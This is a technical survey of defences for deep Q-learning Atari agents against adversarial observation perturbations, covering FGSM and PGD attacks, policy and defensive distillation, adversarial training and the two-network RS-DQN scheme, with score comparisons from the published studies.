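# Distillation and Second-Network Defences for Deep Q-Learning Agents Under Adversarial Observations

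## Deep Q-learning, perturbed observations and policy distillation

Deep Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from reward instead of labelled examples. A neural network called a deep Q-network (DQN) takes in an observation, such as the screen of a video game, and estimates how much reward will follow each available action. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Such agents outscore human players on many Atari games, but an attacker can make an agent that was winning every point lose them all by changing each pixel too slightly for a viewer to notice.

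Several defences against this attack use two networks. In some, a student network learns to copy the actions of a normally trained Q-network and to keep choosing them when an attacker alters the observation. Others add a network that estimates the return the agent would still collect under the worst attack. Some researchers argue instead that one network is enough if training makes its outputs stable. Most of the key experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and use a few Atari games.

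### The Q-network and its training target

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the first DQNs on seven Atari games, using the same architecture and settings for each. A preprocessing step converts the console's 210 by 160 colour frames to greyscale, shrinks and crops them to 84 by 84 pixels, and stacks the latest four, because a single frame doesn't show motion. One frame of Pong, for example, shows where the ball is but not where it is heading. The network's input is thus 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. It has one output per legal action, of which these games have between 4 and 18, so a single pass through the network estimates the value of every action.

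Each output is a Q-value. The ideal Q-value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and plays as well as possible afterwards. Discounting multiplies reward by a factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point scored 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point today. The ideal values satisfy the Bellman equation

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right],$$

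where $r$ is the immediate reward and $s'$ the next state. An agent that always picks the action with the largest Q-value follows the greedy policy, a policy being any rule that maps observations to actions. Only the order of the outputs affects its behaviour. Q-values of 5.01 and 5.00 produce the same action as 50 and 0, although a much smaller disturbance suffices to reverse them.

Training turns the Bellman equation into a regression problem. For a recorded step $(s,a,r,s')$ the network with weights $\theta$ minimises

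$$\left(\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta) \,\right)^2 .$$

The first two terms form the target, which is called bootstrapped because most of it comes from the network's own estimate for the next state. Suppose the agent receives no reward at this step and the best Q-value in the next state is 0.80. The target is then 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.792, and if the network currently outputs 0.70 for the action taken, the update pushes that output upwards. Unlike the fixed labels in image classification, these targets change as the weights change, and an error in one state's estimate carries over into the targets of the states that lead to it.

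Two devices stabilise this loop. The first is a target network, an older copy of the Q-network that supplies the weights $\theta^-$ in the target. The algorithm refreshes this copy only at intervals, so the target does not shift with every update. The second is a replay buffer, which stores past steps and supplies a random batch for each update. Mnih and colleagues kept the last million frames and drew 32 steps at a time. Random sampling helps because consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, which makes them poor training data when taken in order. The current policy also determines what the agent observes next. If its preferred action switches from left to right, the incoming data changes too, and Mnih and colleagues warned that such feedback can trap the weights in a bad solution or make them diverge. The buffer reduces this feedback by mixing data from many earlier versions of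 the policy. During training, the agent also takes some random actions to explore.

### What the attacker may change

In this threat model, the attacker changes what the agent observes but not the game itself. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) gave the standard formal definition in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. When the true state is $s$, the attacker shows the agent a substitute $\nu(s)$ from a permitted set $B(s)$. The agent chooses its action based on the substitute, but the reward and next state still depend on $s$ and that action. Their example is a car that plans its route from an erroneous GPS position and drives into a wall. Behzadan and Munir (2017) made the same distinction for video games in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, where the attacker can alter pixel values but not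 the score.

In the Atari experiments the permitted set is a small box around the true observation,

$$B(s) = \{\hat{s} : \|\hat{s} - s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\},$$

which means that no single input may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. With pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the usual budget of 1/255 is one step of brightness in an ordinary 8-bit image. The attacker normally knows the network's weights. It also perturbs the whole stack of four frames afresh at every decision, whereas someone tampering with the screen would alter each frame once and then live with that change for as long as the frame stayed in the stack. Fischer, Stalder and colleagues (2019), in *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, conceded that attacks on single frames fit the setting better in concept, and chose stack attacks because they are more efficient to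 run.

For a fixed policy $\pi$, the worst-attack value is the lowest expected return that any attacker within the budget can force, $\min_\nu \tilde{V}_{\pi\circ\nu}(s)$, where $\pi\circ\nu$ denotes the policy acting on altered observations. It can be much lower than the ordinary value. Zhang and colleagues constructed a three-state environment in which the best ordinary policy earns nothing once an attacker swaps the observations, while a random policy, which ignores its observations, still earns some reward. Computing the worst-attack value exactly requires searching over every permitted perturbation in every state and knowing how the game responds. Experimenters therefore run a particular attack and report the average game score under it (the attacked score) alongside the score on true observations (the clean score). The attacked score is an optimistic estimate of the agent's worst-case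 performance, because a better attack could lower it further.

### Finding a harmful perturbation

The cheapest attack in common use is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, devised for image classifiers. It computes how the loss $L$ on the correct label $y$ changes with each input, then moves every input by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

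$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

A DQN has no correct label, so in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) assumed that a trained agent plays well and used its preferred action as the label. The greedy policy puts all its weight on one action, and a tiny change in the input almost never changes which one, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. They therefore used a softmax to turn the Q-values into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them. They used the softmax only to compute the attack, and the agent still acts greedily.

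Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient at each new point:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B(x)}\!\left( x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right) \right).$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves any input outside the budget back to its edge. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence comes from image classifiers, where harm means one wrong answer. In a game, harm accumulates over many decisions, but PGD only makes the agent's preferred action look bad, regardless of how harmful the replacement is. PA-AD addresses this limitation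 by using reinforcement learning to train an attacker to lower the agent's total reward.

Simple arithmetic explains why such small changes can do so much. Let the gap between the Q-values of two actions be a linear function of the inputs, $g(x) = w^\top x + b$. The attacker who wants to shrink the gap lowers each input that has a positive weight and raises each one that has a negative weight. Every input then contributes to the same end, and the gap shifts by

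$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon \, m \, n,$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ the mean absolute weight. For a stack of Atari frames $n$ = 28,224. Take $m$ = 0.01 for illustration and a budget of 1/255. The shift is 28,224 × 0.01 / 255, or about 1.1. DQN training usually clips each reward to at most one point in either direction, so a shift of 1.1 outweighs a whole immediate point, and an agent that preferred one action by a full 1.0 would switch to the other.

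Random noise of the same size moves the gap far less, because its contributions mostly cancel. If every weight had magnitude 0.01, choosing the sign of each change at random would typically move the gap by about 0.007, while the attack moves it 168 times as far. Training on noise also gives weak protection against the attack. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images with random perturbations of the attack's size, it still misclassified at least 86% of FGSM images.

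The linear explanation is only approximate, because real networks are not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined how networks behave along the line from an image to its attacked version and found more non-linearity in the FGSM direction than in random directions, contrary to the assumption behind the linear explanation. The sum still shows how thousands of invisible changes can add up, but it ignores how the gradient changes along the way, which is a reason to recompute the gradient as PGD does.

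### What happens to an undefended agent

Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, and the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's. Zhang and colleagues' undefended DQN scored 21.0, the maximum, on true observations. Under ten-step PGD with a budget of 1/255, it scored −21.0, the minimum, in all 50 episodes. Fischer and colleagues had reported a similar result a year earlier with four-step PGD and a budget of 0.004. They also tested the other games used to compare later defences. Their averages over 15 games for an undefended DQN were as follows.

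| Game | Possible scores | Clean score | Attacked score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −21 to 21 | 20.20 | −20.73 |
| Freeway | 0 to about 34 | 33.00 | 0.00 |
| Bank Heist | 0 upwards, no fixed ceiling | 222.00 | 3.33 |
| Boxing | −100 to 100 | 95.87 | −2.80 |
| Road Runner | 0 upwards, no fixed ceiling | 9,406.67 | 0.00 |

Freeway awards a point each time a chicken crosses a busy road within the time limit, and Boxing counts punches landed minus punches taken. In Pong, Freeway and Road Runner, the attack lowers the agent's score to the minimum or very close to it, so a stronger attack could hardly lower it further. In Boxing, the agent loses its skill and ends up roughly level with its opponent, which is well above the worst possible score.

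Scores in Bank Heist and Road Runner need more careful interpretation. Both games have several levels, and Fischer and colleagues observed that the agent usually learned only the first, so it did well in one episode and scored close to nothing in the next. Their clean Bank Heist score had a mean of 222 and a standard deviation of 239. Zhang and colleagues used their own implementation and trained for 6 million frames rather than 4 million. Their undefended DQN scored 1,308 on the same game (56 under attack). A defended agent that scores 200 in Bank Heist may therefore have kept nearly all of the baseline score or lost most of it, depending on which baseline is used.

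Huang and colleagues found that FGSM with a budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step in an 8-bit image, often cut an agent's score by half or more. Storing the altered image in 8 bits would erase so small a change, so the attack works only for someone who can write directly to the network's input. They also found that DQNs were more vulnerable than agents trained with TRPO or A3C. Keeping the weights secret helps only a little. Behzadan and Munir trained two Q-networks on the same stored experience from different starting weights, and more than 70% of the perturbations computed for one also worked on the other.

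### Policy distillation

The defences that train a student network use distillation, a technique invented to make networks smaller. In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) froze the weights of a fully trained DQN, the teacher, and let it play. They stored each observation with the teacher's vector of Q-values $q^T$, then trained a new student network on these pairs to reproduce the teacher's choices. The student doesn't need to bootstrap value estimates, because the teacher provides a target for every observation.

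They compared three ways of measuring the student's error, each summed over the stored observations. Squared error asks the student to copy the Q-values themselves:

$$L_{\mathrm{MSE}} = \|q^T - q^S\|_2^2 .$$

Cross-entropy, which they called negative log likelihood, keeps only the teacher's favourite action and treats the student's outputs as scores for a softmax:

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}} = -\log P_S\!\left(\arg\max_a q^T_a\right).$$

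The Kullback–Leibler (KL) loss compares two probability distributions over actions, after dividing the teacher's Q-values by a temperature $\tau$:

$$L_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_a \mathrm{softmax}(q^T/\tau)_a \,\ln \frac{\mathrm{softmax}(q^T/\tau)_a}{\mathrm{softmax}(q^S)_a} .$$

Suppose a teacher assigns Q-values of 1.00 to "up" and 0.98 to "down". A student that swaps these values always picks the wrong action, yet its squared error is only 0.0008. Such near-ties are common in Atari, where a single action among thousands seldom changes the outcome much. Cross-entropy penalises the mistake adequately, but it treats "down" as simply wrong even though the teacher rated it nearly as good, so it can amplify noise in an imperfect teacher. The KL loss depends on the temperature. At $\tau = 1$ the two actions get probabilities of about 0.505 and 0.495, which barely distinguishes them. Rusu and colleagues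 chose $\tau = 0.01$, which gives about 0.88 and 0.12.

When students were the same size as their teachers, the choice of loss mattered most in Breakout, where the student reached 34% of the teacher's score with squared error, 78% with cross-entropy and 95% with KL. In Pong all three students scored within 6% of the teacher, and in Q*bert all three beat it. On average over ten games, students with a quarter of the teacher's parameters outscored their teachers, and students fifteen times smaller matched them. Rusu and colleagues suggested that Q-learning needs the extra capacity because the network has to represent a succession of policies before it reaches the final one, which is much simpler.

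*Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025) still applies the same KL loss to Q-values, to shrink controllers for mobile networks. But the definition of distillation no longer requires compression. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows the student to be smaller than the teacher, the same size or larger, depending on the purpose. The robust students of Fischer and colleagues have the same architecture as their teachers, and cross-entropy worked better for them than KL.

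### Defensive distillation and its failure

Policy distillation has sometimes been confused with defensive distillation, a different technique that Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed for image classifiers in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. A classifier's final layer produces scores called logits, and a softmax converts them into class probabilities. The defender trains one network with its logits divided by a high temperature $T$, which spreads the probabilities out, and relabels the training images with those probabilities. The defender then trains a second network with the same architecture on the new labels at the same temperature, and sets the temperature back to 1 at test time.

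Rusu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.01 to sharpen a DQN's preferences, whereas Papernot and colleagues used temperatures of up to 100 to soften a classifier's. Papernot and colleagues reported that the success rate of an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on the small photographs in CIFAR10. Accuracy on clean images barely changed. Distillation shrank the gradients that an attacker would follow by factors of up to $10^{30}$.

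Those vanishing gradients accounted for the whole effect. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that a network trained with its logits divided by $T$ learns to make the logits about $T$ times larger. In their replication with $T = 100$, the average total size of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482. Once the temperature returns to 1, logits of that size saturate the softmax, so its outputs are almost exactly 0 or 1 and the gradient disappears, even though the boundary between the classes may be as close as ever. The original attack used the logits directly and failed for a related reason, because it gave equal weight to changes that mattered and changes that did not. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by $T$ before computing the gradient and made two smaller adjustments. Their modified attack produced the chosen wrong label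 on 96.4% of images, compared with 86% against an ordinary network.

Carlini and Wagner's fuller study, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), introduced three new attacks that succeeded every time on both distilled and undistilled networks. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledged that attackers could evade the original defence and proposed a variant to address this.

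The same problem arises when testing a distilled policy. If a student fits the KL loss perfectly at $\tau = 0.01$, the gaps between its outputs must be 100 times as large as the teacher's for the two softmaxes to agree. FGSM and PGD tolerate small gradients because they use only the sign, but they fail when a gradient rounds to zero. A high score under attack is therefore suspect for such a student until someone repeats the attack with the outputs scaled down.

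### Why distillation alone is no defence

Policy distillation is not claimed to make agents robust, and its losses give no reason to expect that it would. They compare student and teacher on observations that the teacher recorded in normal play, so they do not constrain the student's output on the nearby altered observations used in an attack. A student that copied the teacher's function perfectly would also copy its weaknesses, and there is no particular reason an imperfect copy would be more robust. Fischer and colleagues stated that the distillation step "is not a defense by itself".

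Adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs that an attack has altered, works fairly well for classifiers because the correct label stays the same when the input changes. Applied directly to a Q-network, it often disrupts learning because the targets depend on the network's own estimates. Policy distillation helps because the targets come from a separate teacher. The student can train on an altered observation while the teacher receives the true one and supplies the action the student should have chosen.

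## Training a separate student network on attacked observations

Fischer and colleagues designed Robust Student-DQN (RS-DQN), which divides the work between two networks to keep altered observations out of the Q-network's training targets. The Q-network learns values from true observations, and a student network learns to pick the Q-network's highest-valued action even when an attack has altered the observation.

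A second network adds complexity, so it is worth using only if adversarial training of the Q-network itself works badly. Several groups tried training the Q-network this way between 2017 and 2020, with mixed results.

### Altered observations inside Q-learning

Q-learning uses each observation in several ways, and the harm from an attack depends on which use it affects. If the attacker alters the observation only when the agent chooses an action, the agent makes a poor move, but the replay buffer still accurately records the result. The network learns from that record much as it learns from a random exploratory move. Later, the same observation serves as the input whose Q-value the update corrects. Altering this input teaches the network to give the right value for a slightly altered observation, which is what a defender wants.

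The damage comes through the next observation, because the target depends on it. If the attacker replaces $s'$ with $\hat{s}'$, the target becomes

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(\hat{s}',a';\theta^-).$$

Take a step with no reward and a best next Q-value of 0.80. The correct target is 0.792. If the attack drags the estimate down to 0.50, the network learns 0.495 instead, and then uses that figure when it builds the target for the state before. Small errors accumulate in the same way. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an attack that lowers the best estimate by 0.01 at every step eventually lowers the learned values by

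$$0.01 \times (0.99 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^3 + \dots) = 0.99,$$

which is almost as much as the largest reward a DQN usually sees in one step. An equal error everywhere would leave the order of the actions, and so the agent's play, unchanged. But an attack moves some estimates more than others, and in Atari the two best actions are often nearly tied.

Accuracy and robustness also place different requirements on a network's outputs. Q-values must be accurate because they are used to compute other training targets, whereas resisting an attack only requires the preferred action's output to stay above the others. One way to ensure this is to widen the gaps between outputs, but a single network cannot do so freely without making its Q-values inaccurate. A separate student network avoids this problem because its outputs are used only to rank actions.

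### Adversarial training of the Q-network itself

Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, took agents that had already learned their task and trained them further under attack. They used Double DQN, a variant in which one network picks the best next action and another supplies its value, which curbs the overestimation that comes from taking a maximum over noisy estimates. Where FGSM only makes the preferred action less likely, Pattanaik and colleagues aimed for the action $a_w$ with the lowest Q-value, by minimising

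$$J(s) = -\log \pi(a_w \mid s),$$

where $\pi$ is the softmax of the Q-values. Their attack tries a number of random step lengths along this gradient. It keeps the altered observation that leads to the worst action, as judged by the target network's Q-values for the true state.

After retraining, the agents balanced the pole in CartPole over a wider range of cart masses and pole lengths. They also did better in Mountain Car, where a weak car has to climb a hill, when the car had barely enough power. The ordinary agents had the same total number of training steps, so the comparison was fair in that respect. But these are gains under altered physics, and Pattanaik and colleagues did not report how the retrained Q-networks performed on altered observations. Their pseudo-code also suggests why the attack did not prevent learning. The attack determines which action the agent takes, but the environment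 responds to the true state, and the update appears to use the true state as well. If so, the attack steered the agent into bad situations without corrupting the training targets.

An attacker who alters observations before they reach the learner is more dangerous, because the altered observations then enter the replay buffer. Behzadan and Munir (2017) studied this setting in a second paper that year, *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*. They trained DQNs on Breakout and Pong and, once scores had nearly levelled off, began altering each incoming observation with probability $p$, using FGSM with a budget of 0.004.

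The outcome depended on $p$. With 20% or 40% of observations altered, scores fell steadily to a low point and then recovered. With 80% or 100% altered, the agents did not recover before the experiments ended. Behzadan and Munir proposed an explanation in which agents can learn from altered observations only once the buffer holds enough of them for random batches to represent them well. The recovered agents played almost as well as the originals on unaltered observations, and they withstood FGSM better than agents that had never been attacked.

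The improvement still left the agent losing at Pong, where Zhang and colleagues report that its score under attack rose from −21 to −5. The test used the same attack, at the same budget, as training. Agents that explored by taking random actions scored higher under attack than agents that explored by adding learned noise to the network's weights, but the agents with weight noise needed fewer iterations to recover during training.

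Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration*, tried to derive where the limit lies. They considered an attacker who always succeeds in changing the agent's action, and wrote the expected error of an update at state $s$ as a mixture of true and altered experience. In simplified notation,

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{error}(s)] = p_{\mathrm{alt}}\left[r' + \gamma V(\hat{s}')\right] + p_{\mathrm{true}}\left[r + \gamma V(s')\right] - V(s),$$

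where $p_{\mathrm{alt}}$ and $p_{\mathrm{true}}$ are the probabilities of drawing an altered or a true experience that begins with $s$, and $r'$ is the reward in the altered one. The altered part biases the update. For the bias to shrink as training goes on, the chance of drawing true experience has to keep rising. If the algorithm samples the buffer uniformly and the attacker is content with any wrong action, Behzadan and Hsu concluded, this requires altering fewer than half of the observations.

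Their CartPole experiment is consistent with that conclusion but does not confirm it. Training recovered quickly at 20% and 40% and failed to recover at 80% and 100%, so any threshold between 40% and 80% would explain the results equally well. The derivation also assumes uniform sampling, but the CartPole settings they list use prioritised replay, which samples steps with large errors more often.

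In the failed runs at the two highest attack rates, the score rose briefly, then collapsed about 50,000 steps after the attack began, which is how long it takes to overwrite the 50,000-step replay buffer. The learner could apparently cope with a heavy attack on its current observations as long as the buffer still held unattacked ones to learn from.

Behzadan and Hsu also criticised the practice of altering all states with equal probability, since a mistake in some states costs much more than in others. They changed the exploration rule instead, so that the agent tries harmful actions more often, in proportion to

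$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\max_{a'}Q(s,a') - Q(s,a)}{\epsilon}\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ here is a temperature that falls during training rather than a perturbation budget. Training became more stable than with ordinary random exploration. As a measure of robustness they trained a second agent to attack each policy. It converged after about 90,000 steps against the ordinary policy and had not converged after 100,000 against the new one, a narrow margin from a single small task.

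The strongest evidence against direct adversarial training comes from Zhang and colleagues, who reran it on four Atari games in 2020. They attacked half of the frames during training and tested with ten-step PGD at a budget of 1/255. The results below are averages over 50 episodes, with standard deviations.

| Game | Clean score after adversarial training | Attacked score after adversarial training |
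|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10.1 ± 6.6 | −21.0 ± 0.0 |
| Freeway | 25.4 ± 0.8 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Bank Heist | 1,126.0 ± 70.9 | 9.4 ± 13.6 |
| Road Runner | 22,944.0 ± 6,532.5 | 14.0 ± 34.7 |

The defence lowered these agents' clean scores in Pong and Freeway and did not protect them from attack. Their clean score in Pong was less than half of the undefended agent's 21.0, and in Freeway they made 25 crossings, compared with the undefended agent's 34. Under attack, they scored the minimum in both games. In Bank Heist, their attacked score was lower than the undefended agent's 56.4.

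Zhang and colleagues' result does not strictly contradict Behzadan and Munir's, because ten-step PGD is a stronger test than single-step FGSM, and attacking 50% of frames is just outside the range that Behzadan and Hsu's condition allows. A rerun at 20% or 40% might have done less harm to the clean scores. It probably would not have helped against PGD, which drove the scores to or near the minimum in all four games.

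The bootstrapped target may not be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues found a similar collapse in agents trained with PPO, a method that adjusts a policy directly and does not take a maximum over Q-values. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, attacking half of the training steps cut PPO's clean score from 3,168 to 174, and attacking all of them cut it to 6. Altered observations can mislead the value function that PPO learns, but they also make the agent act badly and therefore collect poor data. An experiment that altered the inputs to a Q-network while leaving the next observations unaltered would separate the two effects. It would also show how much of the benefit of RS-DQN comes from clean targets, which a single network can also have.

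### From DadQN to Robust Student-DQN

Mirman, Fischer and Vechev proposed a separate, robust agent network in *Distilled Agent DQN for Provable Adversarial Robustness*, which they posted on the conference-reviewing site OpenReview in 2018. According to Zhang and colleagues, their system, DadQN, treats the actions chosen by a DQN as labels, so that a network imitating them can use defences already developed for classifiers. In 2019, Mirman, Fischer and Vechev followed it with RS-DQN, which trains the imitator alongside the Q-network.

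Training in RS-DQN repeats this loop:

1. The student $S$ receives the current observation and takes the action with its highest output, apart from some exploration. The replay buffer stores the step $(s,a,r,s')$.
2. The Q-network updates its weights on a batch from the buffer with the ordinary DQN loss. Every observation in this update is unaltered, including the one in the target.
3. For each sampled state, the Q-network supplies its preferred action, $a^*(s) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a)$, as a label.
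4. PGD searches the permitted set around $s$ for an altered observation at which the student gives $a^*(s)$ a low probability.
5. The student updates its weights to make $a^*(s)$ more probable at that altered observation.

The student's adversarial loss is thus the cross-entropy loss of policy distillation with an attacker inside it:

$$L_S(\theta_S) = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} -\log P_S\!\left(a^*(s)\mid \hat{s}\right)\right],$$

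where $P_S$ is the softmax of the student's outputs. PGD only approximates the maximum. The gradient it follows is the student's, because the student is the network that will face an attacker, and the Q-network never sees the altered observation.

Suppose the Q-network assigns "up" the highest value in some frame of Pong. On the true frame, the student gives "up" a probability of 0.90, for a loss of $-\log 0.90 = 0.11$. PGD then finds an altered frame on which the probability drops to 0.20 and the loss rises to 1.61, so the update concentrates on correcting the error that the attack exposed. The label is still "up" because the game itself hasn't changed. This restores the fixed label that makes adversarial training work for classifiers, as long as the Q-network still ranks "up" highest.

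The Q-network's preferences change during training, particularly between actions of nearly equal value, so the student must learn from changing labels. In the original form of policy distillation, the teacher is frozen and its labels stay fixed. RS-DQN gives up that stability, but it lets the student play, so the student trains on the kind of states it will meet when it acts alone. A frozen teacher that plays for itself records only the states that its own good decisions lead to, whereas an imperfect student's errors lead to other states, which the Q-network also labels.

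Because the student plays, it also has to explore. Fischer and colleagues used noise for this, controlled by a constant $\kappa$ that they set to 4. The right amount of noise is harder to choose than for a Q-network, because the loss puts no limit on the student's outputs and falls as the gap between the preferred action and the rest widens. Noise large enough to change a Q-network's choice may therefore not change a confident student's.

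RS-DQN also has a version for dueling networks, which split their final layers into an estimate of the state's value $V(s)$ and an estimate $A(s,a)$ of how much better or worse each action is. The network combines them as

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a'}A(s,a'),$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. Only the middle term differs between actions in the same state. The label $a^*(s)$ therefore depends on the advantages alone, and a student that copies it does not need to know what the state is worth. In Pong, the value may depend on where the ball is heading several bounces from now, while the choice is still just up or down.

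Most of the scheme's overhead comes during training, when the computer has to hold and update two networks and each PGD step adds a forward and a backward pass through the student. After training, the defender can discard the Q-network and deploy the student, which is no larger than an ordinary DQN. The defender can also replace the PGD-based loss with one based on guaranteed bounds on the student's outputs, which gives a student with certified actions.

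### Convergence of the Q-network

Fischer and colleagues argued that the Q-network still converges whatever the student does, because Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that it can learn the value of good behaviour from data that a different policy collected. The target uses $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the value of the best next action, regardless of the action the student takes next. If a poor student misses the ball in Pong, the buffer records the lost point, and the Q-network learns that the preceding moves were bad. Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the next action the agent actually takes, so its estimates would reflect the student's later mistakes.

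The argument holds for small problems where a table stores a separate value for each state and action. In these problems, Q-learning converges to $Q^*$ if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate falls at a suitable pace. Pattanaik and colleagues pointed out that this guarantee does not generally extend to neural networks, so the stability of RS-DQN depends on how stable DQN training is in practice. Separating the two networks prevents the student's adversarial loss from distorting the Q-network's weights, but does not guarantee that they converge.

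Within a finite training run, the student's behaviour matters a good deal because it determines what experience the Q-network trains on. If the student never gets past the first level of Road Runner, the Q-network gets no experience of the second. If the student keeps failing to copy a particular action, the Q-network gets data on where that action leads only when exploration selects it. RS-DQN, even with its second network, still has the feedback between a policy and its own training data that Mnih and colleagues had warned about in ordinary DQNs.

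Even a perfect Q-network would not ensure a robust student. $Q^*$ gives the best action for an agent that sees the true state, and the student learns to take that action under attack even when it is no longer sensible. Zhang and colleagues' three-state environment is an extreme case because the attacker can show any state in place of any other. Without an attacker, the best choice is action 2 in state 1 and action 1 in states 2 and 3, so the student receives contradictory labels for observations it cannot tell apart. If the three states occur equally often, the adversarial loss is lowest when the student gives action 1 a probability of two thirds whatever it observes. Acting greedily, the student then always takes action 1, which earns a reward at every step if it starts in state 2 or 3 but nothing if it starts in state 1. A random policy earns some reward from all three starting states.

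In Atari games, an attacker with a budget of one brightness step should rarely be able to make one situation look like another that calls for a different action, because a moving ball or car usually changes the pixels it crosses by many steps. Copying the best unattacked policy is harder to justify at larger budgets, or with sensors that already blur important distinctions.

### Experiments on Atari

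Fischer and colleagues tested RS-DQN on Pong, Freeway, Bank Heist, Boxing and Road Runner. They trained each agent for 4 million frames, averaged its score over 15 evaluation games, and used an attack budget of 0.004, slightly more than one brightness level. The PGD attack took one step during training and 1, 4 or 50 steps in testing. The longer tests matter because they go beyond the attack the student trained against, which Behzadan and Munir's FGSM test did not.

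Under the four-step attack, the undefended DQN scored −20.73 in Pong, losing by about 21 to 0, while the RS-DQN student scored 15.87, winning by about 21 to 5. Direct adversarial training had done much worse. Zhang and colleagues' adversarially trained agent lost every point under PGD, and the score of −5 that they cite for Behzadan and Munir was against a weaker attack.

Fischer and colleagues then considered an attacker who is present while the agent learns. The obvious method would be to push the agent away from its preferred action, as in a test-time attack. Early in training this may accomplish little, because the preferred action is often a bad one and being pushed off it amounts to extra exploration. They reversed the sign of the attack instead:

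$$s^{t+1} = \Pi_{B(s)}\!\left(s^t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_s L(\theta,s^t,a)\right)\right),$$

where $a$ is the action that the agent already prefers. PGD normally climbs the loss on that action, and this version descends it, so the altered observation makes the agent more confident in what it was going to do anyway. An untrained agent that happens to favour moving up in Pong will go on moving up. The attack does not cause any particular blunder, but it can entrench bad habits by making the agent less likely to try anything else.

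The convergence argument only partly covers this attacker. If the attack affects the student's choice of action and the buffer receives true observations, the Q-network can still learn from whatever the student does, provided there is still enough exploration. If the altered observations also enter the buffer, the Q-network's targets are again exposed to the attack, as in direct adversarial training.

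RS-DQN nevertheless learned well under the attack. Zhang and colleagues later quoted these agents' scores for the four games that they and Fischer and colleagues both used. The table compares those scores with the undefended DQN's. All tests used the four-step attack.

| Game | Undefended DQN, clean | Undefended DQN, attacked | RS-DQN trained under attack, clean | RS-DQN trained under attack, attacked |
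|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.20 | −20.73 | 19.73 | 18.13 |
| Freeway | 33.00 | 0.00 | 32.93 | 32.53 |
| Bank Heist | 222.00 | 3.33 | 238.66 | 190.67 |
| Road Runner | 9,406.67 | 0.00 | 12,106.67 | 5,753.33 |

In Freeway, the test-time attack lowered the student's score by less than half a crossing, whereas it had stopped the undefended agent from crossing at all. In Pong, the student trained under attack scored slightly higher than the one trained without it, 18.13 against 15.87. The hostile training may not have caused this improvement, since separate training runs of the same algorithm often differ by a few points.

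Zhang and colleagues presented these figures simply as imitation learning results when comparing them with SA-DQN, their own single-network defence. Readers of their table could easily miss that the RS-DQN agents, unlike the SA-DQN agents, had faced an attacker throughout training. Zhang and colleagues attributed SA-DQN's higher scores in most games to learning the agent directly instead of in two steps. Differences in implementation are at least as plausible a cause where the undefended baselines differ widely. In Bank Heist, for example, Zhang and colleagues' undefended DQN scored about six times as much as Fischer and colleagues'.

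The same caution applies to comparing RS-DQN with direct adversarial training. Their Freeway scores under attack, 32.53 and 0.0, come from different code and different training lengths, and the agent with the lower score faced ten PGD steps instead of four. The gap in Pong and Freeway is so wide that these differences probably don't explain all of it, but they make it impossible to say how much the second network contributed by itself.

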